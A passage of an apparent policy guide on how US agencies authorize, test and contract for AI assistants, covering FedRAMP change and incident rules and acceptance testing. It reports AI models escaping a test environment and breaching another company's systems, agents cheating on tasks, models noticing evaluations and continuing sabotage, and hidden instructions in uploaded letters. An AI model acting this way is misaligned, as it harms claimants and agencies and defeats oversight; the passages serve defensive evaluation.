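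GSA's position is hard to reconcile with the rule that agencies must presume a FedRAMP certification to be adequate. An agency assumes that FedRAMP has checked the service, while FedRAMP says that the agency decides whether the service is secure enough. Many agencies lack the staff to read the package closely, and in those cases nobody in the government makes that decision. An authorizing official should therefore treat the certification as evidence that someone still has to read, starting with any cover report or list of unresolved problems.

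### Who pays the assessor

The vendor chooses and pays the assessor that examines its service, so an assessor that gets a reputation for harsh reports may lose clients. Dudley and Burke report that FedRAMP used to encourage assessors to pass on confidentially any criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two firms Microsoft had hired, told FedRAMP confidentially in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed.

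Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine, and says its discussions with FedRAMP were not a back channel. Coalfire did not answer the reporters' questions. GSA said that paying an assessor creates no inherent conflict for professionals who meet ethical standards, and that assessors should put any concerns in a formal finding. Companies also pay their own auditors, and most audits are honest. But if an agency has to call an assessor privately to learn the assessor's real opinion, it can't rely much on the official report.

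The rules that took effect in July 2026 are stricter. FedRAMP (2026) requires assessors to pass a yearly check by an accreditation body and a full reassessment every two years. Assessments must not be "influenced by provider demands", and a firm that has advised a vendor on a service must wait two years before assessing that service. A firm that loses its recognition twice can never regain it.

The assessor must also write a summary of the results, and FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires it to include any failures and disputes. This should reveal some of what assessors used to say only in private. However, FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment report. The assessor gives the summary to the vendor, which puts it in the package, though the assessor must check that the vendor has not changed the meaning of what the assessor wrote.

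Under all of these rules, the vendor still pays its assessor. FedRAMP can assess a service itself, but it describes this as "extremely rare" and limits it to services it has explicitly prioritized. If FedRAMP assigned the assessor and collected the fee from the vendor, the assessor would lose most of its incentive to please the vendor. But this would require more staff, and FedRAMP has lost many of the people it had.

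### Whether automated evidence would have helped

FedRAMP introduced the 20x certification partly to replace long documents with evidence it calls clearer, more measurable and more reusable. The GCC High review is a good test of that claim because the gaps are known.

FedRAMP 20x would probably have helped with vulnerabilities. The reviewers doubted that Microsoft was scanning for flaws and fixing them on time. An automated record can show how long each flaw stayed open, and it would be much harder to dispute than a white paper.

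It would have only partly helped with encryption. One of the indicators requires the vendor to encrypt information or secure it in some other way, and an automated check could read the settings of every known connection between servers. But some of GCC High's connections may not have been known. According to Dudley and Burke, even Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map the architecture of its products, some of which rest on decades-old code. An automated check would miss an unencrypted connection that wasn't in the inventory. Most AI companies have much newer systems than Microsoft's, so this should be less of a problem for a service like ChatGPT.

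The 20x indicators would not have helped with the engineers in China, because none of the 46 covers the nationality or location of the vendor's staff. An agency that cares about this has to ask the vendor and put the answer in the contract.

Automated evidence still depends on people. The vendor writes the checks, and an assessor must decide whether they measure the right thing. The assessment firm Schellman reports that most vendors are only "partially automated". Its assessors review scripts and code live, then document in detail where the automation stops. According to AWS, the pilot for Moderate certifications, the level OpenAI announced for ChatGPT, required automation for only 70 percent of the indicators. An official who relies on one of the pilot certifications should ask which indicators the vendor proved without automation.

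Watching the live system is better than reading a document, but a dishonest vendor can stage a demonstration too. In an indictment described by Dudley and Burke, prosecutors accuse a former Accenture employee of telling colleagues to hide the "true state of the system" from assessors during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Assessors can protect themselves by choosing which servers to inspect and comparing what they see with records the vendor can't easily alter.

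The ban on unwritten requirements could help or hurt. It addresses Bergin's complaint, since a vendor can now insist on seeing the rule. But the FedRAMP reviewers who distrusted GCC High had little leverage beyond insisting on a diagram that no standard defined, and an assessor today could not demand that diagram unless a rule required it. FedRAMP still tells assessors to test claims against the running service and to report which ones failed, lacked support or remained in dispute.

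A vendor may also get certified despite a gap if it discloses the gap. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) lets a vendor that doesn't follow a rule explain why and describe the resulting risk to customers, provided that a senior official accepts the reason. This is more honest than three years of argument over diagrams, but it leaves the agency responsible for noticing the disclosure and deciding whether to accept the risk.

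The best protection 20x offers against another GCC High may be its order of review rather than its automation. Under the older route, an agency had to approve a service before FedRAMP finished its review, so the service could spread while the review dragged on. A 20x applicant goes straight to FedRAMP, which can reject the product before any agency depends on it. That advantage disappears if agencies widely adopt a service that holds only the entry-level Class A certification, because FedRAMP would then face the same pressure to approve it when the vendor applied for a higher class.

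It is too early to know how well any of this works. Will counted only one full Class C certification in early November, and GCC High could not yet apply for 20x at its own level. For a service with the older type of certification, an official should ask which of the product's components the reviewers examined. The 2024 review of GCC High covered two components.

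## Keeping a clearance when the model changes or an incident occurs

An independent assessor examines a FedRAMP-certified service about once a year, and an AI vendor may add several models in that time. The vendor doesn't have to reapply for each one. It keeps its certification by classifying every change, notifying customers when the rules require it, fixing vulnerabilities and reporting incidents. These duties concern security rather than model behavior, so an agency that has tested how a model behaves needs its own plan for when the vendor replaces that model.

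### How a vendor classifies a change

Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the vendor first decides whether a change is significant, meaning that it is likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. If it is, the vendor checks, in order, whether the change would move the whole service to another class, whether it is routine, and whether it is transformative. A significant change that is none of these is adaptive.

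| Type of change | Example | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Class change** | Moving the whole service from Class B to Class C | Get a new assessment |
| **Routine recurring** | Ordinary patches, extra server capacity | No notice needed |
| **Transformative** | An AI feature that affects federal data in a new way, such as training on it or sending it to another company's service | Notify customers 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and of verifying the change |
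| **Adaptive** | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |

Whether a change to an AI service is adaptive or transformative depends mainly on where the data goes. A vendor makes an adaptive change if it installs a newer model on the servers that already run the old one, and a transformative change if it sends scanned letters to another company's model for transcription.

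The rules give no example of a smaller update, such as retraining the existing model slightly or rewriting the vendor's standing instructions to it. A vendor could classify such an update as routine because it is a normal improvement, or decide that it doesn't affect security. Customers would get no notice in either case, although the update could change the assistant's summaries as much as a new model would. The vendor must keep records of how it classified each change, but it has to show them only to FedRAMP, and only on request.

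The notices have two other gaps. The change rules cover only Classes B to D, so an agency using a Class A service can't rely on them. In an emergency, a vendor may make even a transformative change and send the paperwork afterwards.

### A model added on August 3

Suppose the benefits agency's vendor follows these rules and finishes adding a model on Monday, August 3, 2026. It then has ten business days, August 4 through August 17, to notify the agency. If it had instead planned to start a transformative change on August 3, it would have had to send the agency a first notice by June 18 and its final plans by July 20, with weekends and two federal holidays left out of the count.

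If the new model becomes the default immediately, caseworkers could use it for two weeks before the agency gets a formal notice. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year would decide about 4,000 in that time using a model it had never tested. A gradual rollout could lengthen the wait, because the two weeks start only when the vendor finishes the rollout.

The notice must give the reason for the change, the effect on customers, the vendor's analysis of the business or security impact, and any new risks the vendor has identified. The vendor may include a comparison of the new model's answers with the old one's but doesn't have to, so the agency should ask for one. Vendors must also publish their notices as structured data and keep a year's worth available, so the agency can set up an automatic alert for any notice that mentions a model.

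### Controlling the switch

The benefits agency's best protection is to decide when its staff change models, so it should pin the version it tested. Pinning means requesting one specific version by name, which software that calls a model through an API can usually do. If the software requests a general name instead, the vendor redirects that name to its latest model.

Pinning a model version fixes the model, but the vendor can still change the filters, search tools and standing instructions around it. Pinning also works only until the vendor retires that version, so the agency should ask for the retirement date when it pins and leave time to test a successor.

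Some chat products let staff choose models from a menu. If the product allows it, an administrator should switch off new models until the agency has tested them. The agency can also require advance notice of model changes in the contract, then run the same case files through the old and new models and compare the results before switching. The authorizing official can make this testing binding by naming the tested model in the ATO and requiring a retest before caseworkers use another.

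### Notice instead of permission

FedRAMP used to make vendors request permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls that requirement one of the largest incentives for vendors to build separate government versions of their services, and argues that using notices instead will give agencies the latest capabilities "without undue delay". The delay affected AWS's government customers, who in May 2025 were still getting models about a year old.

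Old models can also be less secure. Attackers have had longer to find prompts that manipulate them, and a vendor may fix those weaknesses only in its newer models. An agency that had to wait a year for permission to upgrade would remain exposed to these attacks in the meantime.

The argument against the rule is that it treats a model as an interchangeable part. A new model may receive the same data as the old one and still be much more capable, so it could do more damage if it made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction. The vendor also makes the classification itself, and has an interest in choosing the category that lets it release the model first.

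FedRAMP's definitions offer a partial answer. FedRAMP (2026) defines a transformative change as one with substantive potential security risks that are likely to affect existing risk decisions, and requires vendors to follow its definitions precisely. If a new model were far better than the last at breaking into computers, an agency could reasonably argue that adding it was transformative, even though FedRAMP lists adding a model as an example of an adaptive change.

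Requiring permission again seems worse than either reading, since FedRAMP has no tests for deciding whether a new model is good enough. A better compromise would be for vendors to add new models immediately but leave them switched off until each customer turns them on. The rules allow this but don't require it.

### The GPT-5.6 release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, 2026, after staggering the rollout at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Nextgov/FCW reported that agencies could use the model through the certified ChatGPT service by August 4. Between those dates, MeriTalk reported, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had left a test environment and breached systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation for which OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards.

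The August release looks adaptive because it only added models to that service. The new change rules won't bind existing certifications until January 1, 2027, and even if OpenAI had adopted them early, it could have released the models first and notified agencies up to ten business days later. An agency might argue that the notice should have included the breach as a new risk, but its staff could already have been using the model by then.

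How much the incident should worry the benefits agency depends on how it plans to use the model. The incident is weak evidence about a chat assistant that summarizes medical files with its normal safeguards on, but it is more relevant to an agent that can reach many of the agency's systems. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials and security experts think similar breaches could reach government networks through agencies' adoption of AI, their aging systems and their contractors.

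An agency that had restricted its staff to GPT-5.5 could have waited for the investigation and would have had time to look at features its earlier tests didn't cover. For example, Sol has an "ultra" mode that works harder on a task and delegates parts of it. If OpenAI offered this mode to agencies and all the work stayed inside the certified service, OpenAI could probably call the change adaptive, but an agency would learn little about how well the mode works from its tests of ordinary chat.

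### What FedRAMP's director asked of vendors

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, had a message for companies that say they lack the resources to fix a known, exploitable, internet-facing flaw within days: "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." He was speaking at an industry conference in Washington, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). He also asked vendors to have their security, engineering and product teams work together instead of leaving FedRAMP to compliance staff.

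Waterman announced no new enforcement. His demands were about vendors' ability to defend themselves against attacks carried out by AI, and he didn't ask them to withhold any model from agencies.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the repair deadlines, which depend on the class of the service, whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw, and an impact rating from 1 to 5. A flaw that could disrupt one agency's use of the service rates 3, and one that could expose or corrupt most of the data at several agencies rates 5. The table also includes the time for evaluating a flaw, from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), and the deadlines for serious incidents (rated 3 to 5), from FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026).

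| | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a newly detected flaw | 7 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| Reduce a likely exploitable flaw rated 5, reachable from the internet | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| Reduce a likely exploitable flaw rated 5, not reachable from the internet | 8 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| First report of a serious incident | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Updates during a serious incident | 1 business day | 6 hours | 3 hours |
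| Final report after recovery | 3 business days | 6 hours | 3 hours |

The rules on vulnerabilities are less strict than Waterman's speech suggests. The deadlines in the first three rows are recommendations, and a vendor can meet the repair deadlines by lowering a flaw's impact rating without eliminating it. The repair period also starts only after the evaluation, so a Class C vendor could take a week to address the worst kind of flaw and still be on time.

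The reporting duties are firmer. Vendors must update customers on their vulnerability work at least monthly, and must label a flaw "accepted" if they will not have dealt with it within 192 days. FedRAMP suggests that agencies generally review only the overdue and accepted flaws rated above 2, which should make the monthly report manageable for a small security office.

Both sets of vulnerability rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026) moved the date up by almost six months after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a directive in June on faster repairs. A vendor that isn't ready can keep its certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. FedRAMP also announced on December 1 that it was starting initiatives to close out all remaining certifications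 under the older Rev5 process.

A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions could count as a vulnerability under these rules, because FedRAMP's definition includes any attribute of software that could help someone defeat the controls protecting information. A vulnerability is "internet-reachable" if the harmful input comes from the internet, even when the vulnerable software isn't directly connected to the internet. A letter that a claimant uploads through the agency's public website would count as input from the internet.

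If such a letter could make the assistant leak most of the files at several agencies, a Class C vendor should reduce the risk within two days of evaluating the flaw. The vendor probably can't retrain the model that quickly, so it might have to cut off the assistant's outside connections instead. It should also treat the flaw as a reportable incident until it has lowered the flaw's rating, even if nobody has exploited it yet.

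### When the vendor must report an incident

FedRAMP used to set a single one-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Proposes Major Overhaul of Incident Reporting Requirements, Solicits Feedback* (2026) explains that FedRAMP thought vendors often underreported because the old rules were too broad and unclear. Under the new rules, a vendor must report an incident that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, but does not have to report an outage alone.

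An agency may hear of a breach later than the short deadlines suggest. The clock starts only after the vendor has decided that an incident is reportable and has either rated it or accepted the default rating of 5. FedRAMP requires the vendor to decide "promptly" but sets no limit in hours. A vendor that discovers a break-in on Monday and spends a day working out whether it touched federal data could report it on Tuesday and still meet a one-hour deadline.

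FedRAMP can review a vendor that never seems to report anything. If the vendor lacks proper procedures, it has three months to put them in place or it may lose its certification.

### Whether a bad answer is reportable

A purely behavioral failure is usually not reportable. Suppose the vendor discovers that its new model leaves a medical report out of 2 percent of its summaries. However many claims the omissions affect, the vendor has no incident to report under FedRAMP's rules, because the original files are intact and only authorized staff have seen them.

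Biased advice might qualify as an incident if it illegally disadvantages one group, because the statutory definition includes violations of law. It still wouldn't be reportable, because it doesn't expose or alter the agency's data.

Incidents caused by hidden instructions are harder to classify. If instructions hidden in a claimant's letter cause the assistant to send a file to an outsider, the vendor has to report the loss of confidentiality. If they only make the summary describe the disability as severe, the vendor's duty to report depends on whether the summary is federal customer data, which FedRAMP defines as information that an agency or its users "upload, store, or otherwise supply" to the service. The vendor's model wrote the summary, so the agency didn't supply it, but a caseworker who saves the summary in the service has arguably stored it there. The agency should settle this with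 the vendor before an incident occurs.

Agents raise a similar question about reporting. If an agent deletes files from the service without being asked, the agency has lost data, which is a strong argument for reporting. The vendor could reply that the agent's account had permission to delete them, so the deletion was not "without lawful authority", which one part of the statutory definition requires. If the agent instead closes a claim in the agency's own case system, the vendor may not know about it.

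FedRAMP's incident rules probably did not require OpenAI to tell the agencies using its service about the Hugging Face breach itself either, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that it affected federal customer data. The agencies could learn about it from the news because both companies chose to publish.

A pattern of bad summaries might never become public in that way. If 30 agencies each find a few summaries that leave out medical reports, each may treat them as isolated mistakes, while the vendor can see from its support requests that they have a common cause. An agency that wants the vendor to tell it about such patterns has to require this in its contract.

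## Testing model behavior before approving a use

No certifier reads the assistant's summaries, and a vendor that learns they are faulty usually has no duty to tell its customers, so the benefits agency has to find out for itself how often the assistant is wrong. Federal policy requires agencies to test AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, but agencies choose the number of test cases and the acceptable error rate.

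### What OMB requires

In April 2025, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It reserves the strictest duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services.

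OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies rely on it to decide requests for critical federal benefits. The benefits agency could argue that its assistant isn't high-impact because it only summarizes. An official would then have to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official, and the agency would have to publish a summary of the explanation.

Under the memo, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the assistant may qualify even if a caseworker makes the final decision. It depends on how caseworkers use the summary. The agency presumably wants the assistant so that caseworkers can read a summary instead of 300 pages of records, and in that case the summary is the basis for the decision. If caseworkers also read the file, the file is probably still the basis. The agency could check this by counting in its logs how often caseworkers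 open the underlying records before they decide.

Translation is easy to overlook, but OMB presumes it is high-impact when it directly informs an agency decision. The assistant could therefore become high-impact when a caseworker asks it to translate a medical report from Spanish.

For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What it means for the benefits assistant |
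|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Try it under conditions that reflect real use, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Compare its expected benefits with the current process, and document its data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights |
| Monitoring | Keep testing, with periodic human review, to catch changes in the model or in the files |
| Training | Teach caseworkers to interpret this assistant's output |
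| Human oversight | Make someone accountable, and add a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Give claimants a timely human review, for which the existing appeals process may serve |
| Feedback | Let caseworkers and the public comment |

An agency employee who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. This signature is separate from the ATO. An authorizing official could reasonably accept the system's security risks while the head of the disability program refuses to use the summaries.

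Agencies rarely have access to a frontier model's weights or training data. The memo lets them test instead by querying the service and observing its answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The benefits agency should query the service itself, because a vendor that receives the test files could tune its model to them. Vought tells agencies to ensure that vendors are not relying on test data to train their systems.

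### Exemptions and compliance

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still follow the practices where it can and let people opt out where possible. The exemption covers only OMB's AI rules, so the agency still can't put real case files into a service it has not authorized.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year.

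The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. It does cover other military uses. The medical board would probably have to follow all seven practices, since its decisions can end a career.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following the practices. An agency that can't do so for a high-impact use must safely stop using the AI. There is little public evidence of how many agencies met the deadline. Agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses and summaries of any waivers, or state that they have none, but they don't have to publish their test results. An outsider can therefore find out that an agency uses AI for benefits decisions, but not how often the AI makes mistakes.

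Even full compliance might provide little evidence of how an assistant behaves. An agency could arguably meet the testing requirement by running its assistant on ten files and recording that the summaries looked good.

### Help from GSA and NIST

GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency, gives agencies free access to USAi, which it calls an "evaluation suite." Staff can use it to try AI tools for chat, coding and document summaries. The benefits agency could use it to compare several models on invented files before choosing a vendor.

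In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with developers to test their commercial AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes the agreement as supporting USAi's evaluation needs. GSA said it aimed to develop clearer and more consistent ways to test AI before agencies use it in real work. According to MeriTalk, CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

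As of early December, neither organization appears to have published results from this work for any named model. Such results would help an agency narrow its choices, but another agency's tests on similar work may help more. The memo tells agencies to reuse each other's assessments of AI performance, so the benefits agency could ask whether the Department of Veterans Affairs has tested summaries of medical records.

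### What the government learns before a release

The government can also test some models before their public release. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI announced agreements with the three developers on May 5, 2026. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government access top models up to 30 days before release.

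Agencies that buy the models see little of what this testing produces. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced its framework for evaluating frontier models but was not releasing it publicly. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Even if every model on the market has passed a government test, a buyer can't use that as evidence that a model suits its purpose without knowing what the government tests and what counts as passing. The framework concerns the capabilities of frontier models, and a model too weak to help with a cyberattack may still write poor summaries. The agency can ask the vendor whether the government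 tested the exact version on offer and whether the vendor may share any results.

### Testing in the Defense Department

Security authorizations at the Defense Department leave performance testing to each component, so the medical board has to test its own assistant. For major weapons and other large programs, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also independently oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to Congress.

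In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut this office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. The department argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Critics, including Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cut would leave the office unable to oversee important programs properly.

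The critics have a strong case where AI is part of a weapon or command system, because the office oversees those programs and the military services have an interest in seeing their own programs succeed. The cut probably matters much less for chat assistants, because the office was never likely to test a medical board's summaries or the agents on GenAI.mil.

### Designing an acceptance test

The benefits agency should begin by listing the failures that would hurt a claimant or the agency, and then write a test for each. (Political slant has its own rules, which agencies apply through contracts.)

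| Failure | Test cases | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| The summary leaves out a report that could change the decision | Randomly chosen closed claims in which examiners have marked the decisive records | Omission rate below the agency's limit |
| The summary contains an invented finding | The same claims, with each statement checked against the file | Error rate below the agency's limit |
| The assistant treats groups differently | Pairs of files that are identical except for the claimant's name or sex | No consistent difference between the pairs |
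| The assistant obeys hidden text | Letters with instructions planted by people trying hard to succeed | No successful attack, or another safeguard that stops it |
| An agent exceeds its task | A copy of the case system, with missed deadlines and other temptations | No unapproved action |

Test cases should be as messy as real ones, with crooked scans, doctors who disagree, and a wife's records in her husband's file. If the agency cleans up the files first, the assistant will perform better in the test than in use.

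Closed appeals are easy to use as test cases because the written decision often identifies the evidence that changed the outcome, so a reviewer can quickly check whether the model's summary mentions it. But appeals are unusually hard cases, so the agency should use them to find weaknesses and use a random sample of cases to estimate the overall failure rate.

The agency should set its limit before anyone sees the results. The current process is a sensible starting point, since caseworkers miss things too. If caseworkers working alone overlook a decisive report in 2 percent of the sample files, the agency might require the assistant to overlook one in fewer than 1 percent. It should also test caseworkers and the assistant together, because a caseworker who trusts a good summary may stop looking for mistakes and could then do worse than they did alone.

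### How many cases are enough

Suppose the assistant leaves out a decisive report with the same probability *p* in every file, and that an omission in one file has no effect on the next. The probability of seeing no omissions in *n* files is then:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The agency wants a test that a model with a failure rate of 1 percent would pass by luck no more than 5 percent of the time:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

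Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln 0.99 ≤ ln 0.05. Since ln 0.99 is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the agency needs 299 files without an omission to support a rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. For a limit of 0.1 percent, it replaces 0.99 with 0.999:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That takes 2,995 files. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 300 and 3,000.

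| Clean test cases | Failure rate ruled out, at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in 100,000 claims a year | Failures at that rate in a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 a year | 260,000 a day |
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 a year | 10,000 a day |
| 598 | 0.5% | 500 a year | 5,000 a day |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 a year | 1,000 a day |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every ten years | 1 a day |

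A sales demonstration proves little. As the first row shows, an assistant that fails on a quarter of all files could still produce ten perfect summaries in a row.

A failure rate of 0.1 percent may be excellent for the benefits agency, but at a million requests a day it means 1,000 failures every day. GenAI.mil would reach that volume if about three in five of its 1.7 million users sent one request a day. No practical test before launch can rule out a failure that happens once in a million requests, so a large platform also needs limits on what its agents can do.

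A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 files without a mistake. The agency can reject fewer good models by using more files and allowing some failures. For the same limit and confidence level, it can allow one failure in 473 files or two in 628.

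It has to choose one of these plans in advance. If it started with 299 files and added 174 more whenever it saw one omission, to try to pass under the second plan, a model with a true omission rate of 1 percent would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5.

The arithmetic also holds only if the test files are a random sample of the real workload. Running one file 299 times shows only how the assistant handles that file. If the assistant fails mainly on very long files, and these make up a tenth of all claims, a random sample of 299 would contain only about 30. Thirty clean results rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent, so an agency worried about long files should test them separately.

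If reviewers notice only 80 percent of omissions, finding none in 299 files supports an omission rate below 1.25 percent rather than 1 percent. The agency can estimate the share they miss by adding a few unmarked summaries with known omissions.

If an examiner needs three hours to read each file and mark the decisive records, 299 files take about 900 hours and 2,995 take about 9,000, or more than four years of one person's work. Most agencies can realistically run only the smaller test, unless they can reuse files that someone has already marked. An agency will also want to reuse its own marked files, because the vendor can replace the model without permission and may do so several times a year.

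The agency should treat any hidden instruction that succeeds in testing as a flaw to fix, even if the average success rate is low, because attackers choose which instructions to send and others can copy the ones that work. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 15 letters containing hidden instructions has a 14 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

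### How much models differ

Testing can matter a great deal to the choice of model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

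Cheating here means taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. Faisal reports that an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. An agent at the benefits agency might similarly clear a backlog of incomplete claims by marking them as withdrawn.

The rankings are least reliable among models with similar scores. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1 percent is too small to be a reason for an agency to choose Astra. Astra and Grok 4.7 are much too far apart for the difference to be due to chance. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a buyer may want to read its conflict-of-interest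 policy.

The results apply to particular versions, and an agency may be running a different one. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent, while its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. A military office that uses Grok through GenAI.mil should check which version it has before relying on the figure for Grok 4.7. Even the same version may behave differently in a government service with other tools, filters and standing instructions.

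Models also rank differently depending on which failure is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in documents, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3 percent of the time over 15 attempts. The agency should care more about resistance to hidden instructions than about cheating as long as the benefits assistant only writes summaries, but that would change if the assistant could request records or close claims.

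### When a model suspects a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently when its situation looks like a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

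This makes good results harder to interpret, although the figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because of it. A model could consider the possibility and still do what it would have done anyway. In earlier tests, AISI placed models in situations where sabotage of research was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI cited models' growing awareness of evaluations as a caveat. Opus 4.7 may be less inclined to sabotage, or it may be better at noticing an artificial situation, and the score alone doesn't show which.

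Test awareness is a small problem for the benefits assistant as long as it only summarizes, since a model has no obvious reason to leave out more medical reports when it believes the claim is real. A bigger worry is that the test files are easier than the real ones. Test awareness matters more for an agent that can change records, because the agency relies on the agent to respect limits when nobody is watching.

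The agency can reduce the problem by making the test look like ordinary work. It should use real closed files, the caseworkers' usual instructions and the same connection to the service, and avoid names like "Test Claimant 14". After the ATO, it can also run the assistant on incoming claims for a few weeks without showing the summaries to the caseworkers deciding those claims. Reviewers then compare the summaries with the files. Mistakes in this trial don't harm claimants, and because the claims are real, they contain no artificial details that could reveal the test to the model.

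After launch, the agency should keep checking a random sample of live summaries. If it checks 25 a week, it will have 300 after 12 weeks, enough to repeat the original test. If the failure rate in live use is clearly higher than in the acceptance test, the test was too easy, the model has changed, or the model behaved better because it was being tested. Each time the model changes, the agency has to start the count again.

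The agency also needs a log of what each agent did. AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A common safeguard is to have a second AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. The log should show that model, and anyone who investigates later, every record the agent opened or changed, because the written reasoning may not reveal why it did so.

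## Contract terms on data, neutrality and disclosure

The benefits agency can learn through testing how its assistant behaves, but it needs a contract to make the vendor keep claimants' files out of its training data or notify the agency before introducing a new model. US agencies take most of these conditions from two OMB memoranda, one on buying AI in general and one on political neutrality, and from a clause for contracts run by GSA. GSA rewrote the clause twice in 2026 before it took effect.

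### Data rights and American AI

OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, in April 2025, on the same day as its rules on testing high-impact AI. The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies have put out for bids since the fall of 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them.

Most importantly for the benefits agency, the contract must permanently bar the vendor from using the agency's non-public data, or the assistant's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The vendor may process a claimant's medical records to write a summary, but may not use the records or the summary to improve its next commercial model. It could still train a custom model for the agency alone. Claimants have no say in whether the agency consents, although privacy law limits what the agency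 could agree to.

Agencies must also protect themselves against dependence on one vendor, for example by securing the right to take their data to a competitor. The benefits agency should settle the details before it signs, including whether it can export attached files as well as conversations.

Finally, agencies must maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States. This requirement does not ban foreign AI, and it leaves unclear how an agency should treat an American product built on a foreign open-weight model.

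### The unbiased AI principles

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". OMB issued instructions in December in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which sets out both principles (Vought, 2025).

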